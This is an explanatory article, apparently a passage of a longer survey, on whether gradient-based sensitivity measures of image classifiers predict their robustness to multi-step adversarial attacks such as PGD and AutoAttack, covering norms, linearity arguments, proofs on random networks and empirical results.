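# Do first-order sensitivity measures of neural networks predict robustness to multi-step adversarial attacks?

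## What do first-order measures and multi-step attacks measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. Almost all the research on adversarial examples is about image classification, where the alteration can be too small for a person to see. A network is robust if it keeps giving the right answer under every alteration up to a stated size. Researchers usually estimate robustness by running an algorithm that searches for a harmful alteration of each test image, then counting the images on which the search fails. The attacks they trust most are multi-step attacks, which alter the image in many small steps and recompute the network's derivatives at each one. A first-order measure takes far less computation because it uses only the derivative at the unaltered image, which is the rate at which the output changes as the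 pixels begin to change. The question is how well this measure predicts the result of a multi-step attack.

First-order measures take far less computation than multi-step attacks. One backward pass, a single run through the network in reverse from output to pixels, yields the derivative of one output with respect to every pixel. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct designs in a catalogue of small image networks, each trained on three image collections. They used a one-step attack and three longer ones, which took 40 gradient steps, 100 gradient steps and up to 5,000 queries, and ran each of the longer attacks at seven perturbation sizes. That allows up to 980 gradient steps and 35,000 queries for every test image and every network, not counting the one-step attack. Anyone who searches automatically for a robust architecture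 has to compare thousands of candidates, and would much prefer to rank them after a pass or two. If a first-order measure were reliable, designers could also penalise it during training, without running an attack on every training image.

### The classifier and its derivatives

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values, and returns $K$ scores, one for each class. These scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which people usually read as probabilities. If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

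$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is small when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class. The margin is $z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and the decision boundary is where the margin is zero. An attack can raise the loss considerably while the margin stays positive, leaving the prediction correct.

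The input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the $d$ pixel values. (The same name covers the derivative of a single logit.) The Jacobian $J$ is the full table of derivatives of all the outputs, with entries $J_{c,i} = \partial z_c/\partial x_i$. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the input gradient has 3,072 entries and the Jacobian 30,720. A formula in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, connects the two objects. Slightly rearranged, it reads

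$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x z_i \;-\; \nabla_x z_y .$$

The gradient of the loss is therefore a sum of the Jacobian's rows, weighted according to the network's confidence. As $p_y$ approaches 1, this sum shrinks towards zero even if the Jacobian is large, so loss-based and logit-based measures can give conflicting results for the same network. This shrinkage is one cause of gradient masking, where gradients are small or misleading even though adversarial examples lie nearby.

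### Measuring the size of a perturbation, a gradient and a matrix

Three norms recur throughout the literature:

$$\|v\|_1=\sum_i |v_i|,\qquad \|v\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2},\qquad \|v\|_\infty=\max_i |v_i|.$$

The $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms of the vector $(3,-4)$ are 7, 5 and 4. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ independently. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, so a large change to a few pixels leaves less for the others. Budgets in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. Croce and Hein tested most of their CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by that amount has an $\ell_2$ length of about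 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 in the same study.

The norm used to measure the attack also determines which norm to use for the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, to a first approximation, the best attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the input gradient. The dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and the $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ attack.

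For a matrix such as the Jacobian, two norms matter here:

$$\|J\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c,i} J_{c,i}^2},\qquad \|J\|_2=\max_{\|v\|_2=1}\|Jv\|_2 .$$

The Frobenius norm, on the left, adds up the response over all directions. The spectral norm is the largest response to any one direction of unit length. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a matrix of $M$ rows, each of length one. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{M}$ whether the rows are at right angles or all point the same way, but the spectral norm is 1 in the first case and $\sqrt{M}$ in the second. With ten rows, the worst-case response therefore differs by a factor of 3.16 between two matrices with the same Frobenius norm.

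### The first-order measures and what each leaves out

A first-order measure is any number computed from the input gradient or the Jacobian at the unperturbed image. The simplest is the mean gradient norm, used by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which is the dual norm of $\nabla_x L$ averaged over the images in the data. Computing it takes one backward pass per image. It discards the gradient's direction and the differences between images. It also ignores the margin, except as reflected in the network's confidence, so an image close to the decision boundary and one far from it contribute equally if their gradients have the same norm.

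Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) use the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian $J$ in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass for each of the $K$ classes, or a thousand passes for ImageNet. They instead estimate it by drawing a random unit vector $v$ in logit space and computing $vJ$ in a single backward pass. The expected value of $K\|vJ\|_2^2$ is $\|J\|_F^2$, and the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes a variant that draws the random vector in pixel space and needs only forward computation.

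The Frobenius norm counts all changes in the logits, including those that don't affect the prediction. A perturbation that raises all ten logits equally doesn't change the predicted class, yet sensitivity to it adds to the norm. The norm also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the norm ten times larger but leaves the predictions and the set of adversarial examples unchanged. The spectral norm, which Sokolić and colleagues treat as the measure of a network's sensitivity, depends on scale in the same way. It measures sensitivity in the input direction that changes the logits most, which may not be the direction that raises another class's logit above the correct one's.

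Dividing the margin by a gradient norm removes both defects. The formula comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. For a correctly classified image it is

$$\hat{\Delta}(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_q},$$

where $q=2$ for $\ell_2$ perturbations and $q=1$ for $\ell_\infty$ ones. The numerator is the lead of the correct class over class $k$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can eat into that lead. If the logits are affine functions of the pixels (a weighted sum plus a constant), $\hat\Delta$ is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For a real network the one thing missing is any change in the gradients between the image and the boundary. The DeepFool algorithm itself repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes, so it is a multi-step attack; only its first round gives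 a first-order measure.

Jacobian similarity concerns two networks, $A$ and $B$, looking at the same image. It is the cosine of the angle between their input gradients,

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|_2\,\|g_B\|_2},$$

or between their Jacobians after flattening each into one long vector. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. The cosine carries no information about how long either gradient is or how large a margin either network has.

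### FGSM and PGD

The single-step attack that most papers use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no $\ell_\infty$ attack with the same budget can do better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\epsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction along the way, so a single step only approximates the strongest attack.

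Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one large step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the following form standard.

1. Start from the original image or, more often, from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$, smaller than $\epsilon$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the step follows the sign of the gradient; for an $\ell_2$ budget, as *Prior Convictions* (2018) spells out, it follows the gradient scaled to length one.
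4. If the step has left the allowed region, project back to the nearest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value; for $\ell_2$ it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$. Clip again to the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points if the computing budget permits, and count the image as broken if any run changes its class.

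In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, an $\ell_\infty$ step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

PGD attacks differ in step size, number of steps and number of restarts, so the name alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) fully specifies the attack it uses in a small study of clothing images: 20 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ from a random start, with three restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. This takes 60 gradients per image. The steps of one run add up to $5\epsilon$ per pixel, enough to cross the allowed range of $2\epsilon$ and turn back. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

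Papers use "first-order" in two ways. Mądry and colleagues call PGD a universal "first-order adversary" because it computes only first derivatives. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call iterative attacks "non-first-order" because the outcome depends on more than the derivative at the original image. Both descriptions are accurate. PGD never computes a second derivative, but it evaluates the first derivative at many points, and the differences between those gradients reflect the curvature of the loss. A first-order measure uses only one point. This difference matters in practice because Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative, which means that the first derivative there predicts a lower loss. Larger perturbations were also less aligned with that gradient.

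### Checks on PGD

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes for very confident networks. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of $2\epsilon$, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the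 class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. At the published settings, AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, meaning trained on images that an attack perturbs as training proceeds, adaptive PGD with cross-entropy left 44.75% of images correctly classified and the full AutoAttack ensemble left 44.04%. On a defence that Zhang and Xu published in 2020, the figures were 71.40% and 36.45%. A gradient measure that correlates with PGD accuracy across networks like the second may be predicting PGD's failures as well as the networks' robustness.

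*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the cleanest check for masked gradients because it uses only the class scores, so masked gradients cannot affect it. The $\ell_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes of $\pm\epsilon$. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch, sets each colour channel in the patch to plus or minus $\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The patches shrink over time. If this random search beats PGD on a network, the network's gradients may be masked. Croce and Hein report one such case, a CIFAR-10 defence on which Square Attack left 20.44% of images correctly classified, compared with 39.99% for adaptive PGD with cross-entropy.

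### What counts as the outcome

All the attacks described so far are direct, meaning the attacker searches for the perturbation on the network they want to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and applies it to another, the target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues report that their best CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under the strongest direct attack they tried and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

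Results also depend on whether the experimenter fixes the budget or measures a distance. Robust accuracy belongs to one budget. The adversarial distance of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its classification, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write as

$$\Delta(x)=\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to the class of } x+r \text{ differing from the class of } x .$$

If we know every image's distance, we can compute robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ as the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose distance exceeds $\epsilon$. We cannot recover the distances from robust accuracy at a single budget, because it does not show how they are spread on either side of that budget. The ranking of two networks can also change as the budget grows, and if it does, a measure that ranks them correctly at one budget will rank them wrongly at another.

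An attack finds a perturbation that works, but not necessarily the smallest one, so measured distances can overestimate the true minimum. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm with DeepFool, compared with 4.7% with FGSM. Part of this 25-fold gap arises because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which puts it at a disadvantage when perturbations are measured in $\ell_2$.

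Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measure adversarial damage, the average increase in loss under attack. A gradient norm approximates this damage directly, but predicting a change of class also requires the margin. A measure that predicts damage well therefore may not predict robust accuracy well.

### Three versions of the question

Much of the disagreement over first-order measures comes from treating three prediction problems as one. The most common in the literature is ranking networks, which means predicting whether trained networks with a smaller average gradient or Jacobian keep higher robust accuracy. Jung and colleagues test this with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how many pairs of networks two rankings place in the same order with how many they place in opposite orders.

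A measure that ranks networks correctly by robustness may not rank inputs within one network, where the task is to predict which images an attack will fool at a given budget or which have the shortest adversarial distance. Suppose that every gradient in one network is twice as long as in another. The mean gradient norm may then order the two networks correctly, even though gradient norms don't help identify the vulnerable images in either if those images differ mainly in their margins. Conversely, the ratio of margin to gradient might order the images well within each network but favour the wrong network in a comparison because the loss of one curves more sharply than that of the other.

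How well adversarial examples transfer between two networks can depend on which network they were made on. Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM examples on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one, then tested each set on the other network. The adversarially trained network had a 19.6% error rate on examples from the ordinary network, while the ordinary network had a 40.9% error rate on examples from the adversarially trained one. Gradient alignment alone can't explain a difference like this because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. An explanation would also need another quantity, such as the target's margin or the length of its gradient.

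## Why might a gradient at one point predict an attack of many steps?

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so evaluating the gradient once is enough to determine how the function responds to any perturbation. First-order measures should therefore work well on networks that are nearly linear over the distances an attacker can cover. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary image classifiers are nearly linear in this way, and that this causes adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity.

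### The linear account

Consider a classifier whose margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ separately, and does the most damage by moving every pixel the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by

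$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, d\,\bar w,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average size of a weight. The change to any one pixel stays within $\epsilon$ however large the image is, but the damage grows with every pixel.

Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, each weight has size 0.01, and the margin on some image is 0.5. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one input can lower the margin by only 0.0003. Changing all of them together can lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, which flips the class. A budget of 4.2/255 would have been enough. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the margin is $0.01\times\epsilon\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. The worst perturbation therefore changes the margin 55 times as much as a typical random one of the same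 size per input. To flip the class, a random perturbation would have to lower the margin by almost 29 standard deviations.

This explains why classifiers that tolerate noise can still fail under attack, and why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits while randomly raising or lowering each pixel by $\epsilon$. FGSM produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

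Many components of deep networks are nearly linear, although the networks themselves are not. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers favour these components because near-linearity makes networks easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that it also makes them easy to attack. Their main evidence was that FGSM, which assumes linearity, works. They also plotted a trained network's ten logits as they moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction, and the curves were visibly made of straight pieces.

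FGSM's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The digit experiments used a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range, about eight times the 8/255 that later became usual for CIFAR-10. If one step that large changes the class, the gradient pointed in a direction that leads to a misclassification, but the loss may not have risen at the rate the gradient predicted.

### The damage formula

For a deep network the input gradient takes the place of the weights. Taylor's theorem gives

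$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta+R(\delta),$$

where the remainder $R$ contains everything that depends on how the gradient changes between $x$ and $x+\delta$. If we drop $R$, the attacker only has to maximise a dot product. Writing $\delta=\epsilon v$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\nabla_x L\cdot\delta=\epsilon\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\nabla_x L\cdot v=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_* .$$

The last maximum defines the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest first-order gain from a perturbation of size one. Its value depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Suppose the gradient is $(3,-4)$ and the budget is 0.1. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both coordinates by the full 0.1, so it chooses $(0.1,-0.1)$ and gains 0.7. An $\ell_2$ attacker does best by following the gradient to $(0.06,-0.08)$, which gains 0.5. An $\ell_1$ attacker changes only the more sensitive coordinate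 and gains 0.4. These gains are 0.1 times the gradient's $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, which are the respective dual norms. In general, the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who state this result as a lemma, caution that it is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations and that higher-order terms may dominate at a real budget.

If the formula were exact, the loss would be linear, and fifty steps of PGD would end at the same point as one step of FGSM. The gradient would have the same signs at every step, so PGD with steps of $\epsilon/10$ would move each pixel steadily towards one end of its allowed range. The pixel would reach that end after ten steps from the original image, or after at most twenty from a random start. The projection would undo any further steps.

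The cross-entropy loss curves even when the logits are linear. With two classes, this curvature changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so a single step is still optimal. With ten classes, the probabilities that weight the Jacobian's rows change during the attack, and the best direction can change with them, so extra steps can help a little even against a linear classifier. The DeepFool ratio of margin to gradient avoids this problem because it is computed separately for each rival class.

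### Why larger images should be more vulnerable

In the worked example, the damage is proportional to the number of pixels, $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this overstates the growth, because weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Programmers usually draw a neuron's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which stops signals from growing or dying out across layers. A neuron connected to $d$ pixels then has weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$, and the sizes of all $d$ weights add up to about $\sqrt d$.

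Their theorem extends this from one neuron to nearly any feedforward ReLU network at initialisation. Each entry of a logit's gradient has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient's $\ell_1$ norm therefore grows as $\sqrt d$, and so does the first-order damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a fixed budget. The $\ell_2$ norm doesn't depend on $d$, but an $\ell_2$ budget that allows the same change per pixel must grow as $\sqrt d$, so the damage grows at the same rate. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values. That is 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, so the theorem predicts seven times the first-order damage.

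The proof counts the routes through the network from a pixel to a logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel is a sum over these routes. Each route contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the product of two different routes averages to zero, because the routes part somewhere and the two weights at that point are uncorrelated. This leaves only the squared contributions of individual routes. The square of each weight into a neuron with $n$ inputs averages $2/n$, and the ReLU halves this to $1/n$ per connection. With one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, there are $h$ routes from a pixel to a logit and each contributes $1/(dh)$, so the total is $1/d$ regardless of $h$. Adding more layers multiplies the number of routes and divides each route's contribution by the same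 factor, so the total is still $1/d$.

This argument assumes that the weights have mean zero and variance $2/n$, are uncorrelated within a neuron, and are independent between layers. It also assumes that each ReLU is off half the time, regardless of the weights, and that every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is true of convolutional networks except near the image's border. Most of these assumptions hold by design in a freshly initialised network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about weights fail after training, so they test the prediction separately on trained networks. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and average pooling makes the gradient smaller than predicted.

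If the cancellation gives all the covered architectures about the same gradient norm at initialisation for a given image size, we can't use the norm to choose between them before training. Any useful differences have to come from training or from components such as average pooling.

### Proofs for random networks

The square-root theorem concerns the size of the gradient. It does not show that an attacker who follows the gradient will change the class, because the gradient could turn after a short distance. Several later papers prove that in networks with random weights, the gradient doesn't turn enough to stop the attack.

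They consider a network with a single output $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class, so the margin is $|f(x)|$. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the simplest case,

$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x)+\dots+a_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt k},$$

with $k$ neurons, random weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$ of length about one, random signs $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and an activation function $\psi$ such as the ReLU. They scale the input to have length $\sqrt d$. With high probability the output is then of constant size, and so is the length of the gradient. A step of constant length should therefore be enough to change the sign, and that step is only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's own length.

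For a ReLU network without added constants there is a geometric way to see why the boundary is so close. The output of such a network equals the dot product of its gradient with the input, so

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. In a random network the gradient points in a random direction, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector. The cosine is typically of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image. The left-hand side is the one-step DeepFool estimate of the distance to the boundary.

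That estimate is useful only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the way. For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues show that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, stretches vectors by at most a factor of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, so the gradient hardly changes over a step of constant length. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to the length of the image, but the attacker never needs to go that far. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so for ReLU networks they bound the change in the gradient directly. Daniely and Schacham proved in 2020 that gradient descent with many steps fools random two-layer ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs. Bubeck and colleagues show that one step is enough for much wider networks, provided the width does not grow exponentially with $d$.

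The proof has two ingredients: a gradient that is large relative to the output, and a gradient that barely changes over the step. Together they say how far a first-order measure can be wrong. Let $\hat\Delta=|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, and suppose that within the relevant distance the gradient never differs from its starting value by more than a fraction $\rho<1$ of its original length. Moving straight downhill then reduces the output at a rate of at least $(1-\rho)\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, while no route can reduce it faster than $(1+\rho)\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The true adversarial distance $\Delta$ therefore satisfies

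$$\frac{\hat\Delta}{1+\rho}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{\hat\Delta}{1-\rho}.$$

If the gradient changes by at most a third, the true distance to the decision boundary is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the first-order estimate. No attack, however many steps it takes, can succeed with a perturbation smaller than the lower limit.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use this fraction in their proof sketch. They show that the output is at most some constant $a$, that the gradient's length is at least another constant $C$, and that the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Moving downhill over that distance lowers the output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3}=\tfrac{4a}{3}$, which is enough to flip its sign. Convolutional networks are harder to analyse than fully connected ones because they reuse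 the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel handle this by splitting the image into frequencies, which a convolution processes separately. Their result covers smooth activations but not the ReLU, and requires a fixed depth and layers that don't widen too quickly. Under these conditions, a single gradient step succeeds with a probability of at least 95%. The perturbation is also about as short as it can be, since even a random linear classifier requires one of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

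The change in the gradient is harder to bound in deeper networks, because a change in one layer affects all the layers after it. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) write this change as a sum with one term per layer, and bound each term using the width of the narrowest layer before it. For any fixed depth and sufficiently wide layers, they again find an adversarial example in the gradient direction at a relative distance of order $1/\sqrt d$.

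"Sufficiently wide" is a demanding condition. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer is at least as wide as the product of the depth, a constant and the logarithm of the largest width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and a constant of 1, a largest width of 3,072 would require more than $10^{200}$ neurons. No real network comes close to this width, although real networks may still behave as the theorem describes, for reasons the proof doesn't capture. Bartlett and colleagues also show that some restriction on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can become almost constant, and then it has no adversarial examples.

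### What changes after training

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Indirect evidence suggests that the second ingredient is the one that fails.

The first seems to still hold after ordinary training. For an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.26%, close to the 0.19% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on GoogLeNet. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared, but ordinary training has evidently not moved the boundary far away.

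The second ingredient, a gradient that hardly changes within the budget, is most clearly missing in networks adversarially trained with FGSM. Bubeck and colleagues note that this training can make a network fairly resistant to single-step attacks while multi-step attacks still succeed. If the gradient hardly changed, the single step would have found nearly everything that the longer attack found. Their theorems therefore can't describe these networks.

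The evidence is less clear for ordinarily trained networks. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines which regions lie between an image and its FGSM example. The path crosses many of them, and FGSM directions tend to cross more than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. The crossings do rule out exact linearity, but their number doesn't show how much the gradient changes. A wide random ReLU network also has many region borders close to every image, yet its gradient is nearly constant there because crossing each border switches only one neuron among thousands. Testing the second ingredient would require measuring the total change in the gradient over the attacker's budget.

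### Rival explanations

Some researchers accept that many networks are locally close to linear but deny that linearity explains their vulnerability. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that linearity is not a sufficient explanation and that the problem is the tilt of the decision boundary. A boundary can separate the data correctly and still pass very close to them if it is tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary.

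Linearity and many dimensions are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose every image is a uniform grey of 3,072 pixel values, at level 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other. A linear classifier gives every pixel value a weight of 0.01 and puts the boundary at grey level 0.5. The margin is $0.01\times3072\times0.1$, or 3.07. The weights are the same size as in the earlier example, so an attack at 8/255 again reduces the margin by 0.96, but here that is too little to change the prediction. The attack would need to reach 25.5/255 to do so.

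Adding 0.05 to half of the weights and subtracting 0.05 from the rest tilts the boundary. These changes cancel on every uniform image, so all the predictions and margins stay the same, but the sum of the absolute weights rises from 30.7 to 153.6. An attack at 8/255 now lowers the margin by 4.8 and flips the class, and 5.1/255 would be enough. The classifier is now vulnerable, but it is still linear. The gradient norm grows by a factor of five, and the adversarial distance shrinks by the same factor. Tilting is therefore an objection to linearity as the cause of vulnerability, but not a reason to distrust gradients as a predictor of it.

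Salvatore and colleagues say the linear account struggles to explain why PGD beats FGSM, and offer another explanation based on a mismatch between machine and human perception. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They estimate its dimension with the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is equal in all directions.

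For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A set with about 3,060 dimensions fills most of the space, so every image is close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises, to about 250 in the most robust ones.

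The correlation supports their account, but the sampling method allows another explanation. Random noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the resulting samples are still almost pure noise. A high measured dimension could then be a result of fragility instead of its cause. Salvatore and colleagues find that the distance travelled from the noise shrinks towards zero as the measured dimension rises, which we would expect under either explanation.

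Their explanation is also compatible with gradients being good predictors. If an image is vulnerable because a region of confident error lies nearby, the margin divided by the gradient norm may still be a reasonable estimate of the distance to that region. Why such regions exist is a separate question from whether the gradient at the image can be used to detect them.

Prediction can also succeed without near-linearity, at least for ranking networks. Write the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause on network $A$ as $\epsilon\|g_A\|_*+R_A$, where $g_A$ is the input gradient and $R_A$ is whatever the first-order term misses. If $A$ has the larger gradient, the gradient norms put $A$ and $B$ in the right order of damage whenever

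$$\epsilon\big(\|g_A\|_*-\|g_B\|_*\big)>R_B-R_A .$$

The inequality can hold even when both remainders are large, as long as they are similar or the network with the larger gradient also has the larger remainder. It is most likely to fail when the networks were trained differently, because FGSM training can leave a small gradient and a large remainder. Even if a network is perfectly linear, whether an attack changes its predicted class also depends on the margin. The classifier in the first worked example and the untilted grey-image classifier have the same gradient norm, but only the first fails at 8/255.

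## Do networks with larger gradients fall more easily to multi-step attacks?

Networks with larger gradients usually do fall more easily to multi-step attacks at budgets of about 1/255 of the pixel range, at least if the networks share a design and differ only in how strongly their training discouraged sensitivity. The evidence is weaker when the designs differ, and even weaker at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. All of this evidence compares whole networks rather than images within one network.

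### One design, many training methods

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture, six convolutional layers of 64 channels and a final linear layer, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Only the training method varied. They trained some networks with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient, and others on single-step adversarial images, on images from a seven-step PGD attack, or with a penalty on the differences between the logits' gradients. They applied each method at a range of strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD, measured the share of images whose predicted class changed, and plotted that share against the mean gradient norm.

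Whichever method had produced them, the networks fell close to a single curve relating gradient norm to robustness. The gradient norm accounted for the robustness of the PGD-trained networks as well as it did for that of the others, even though the PGD training loss contains no gradient term and training with it could have made networks robust in a way that the first derivative doesn't reveal.

The choice of attack made little difference to the pattern. On ten networks trained with the $\ell_1$ penalty, the researchers also ran single-step and iterative attacks in both norms, as well as DeepFool. The attacks succeeded on very different numbers of images, but vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm under each one. The choice of gradient norm also made little difference, because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms were nearly proportional across the networks.

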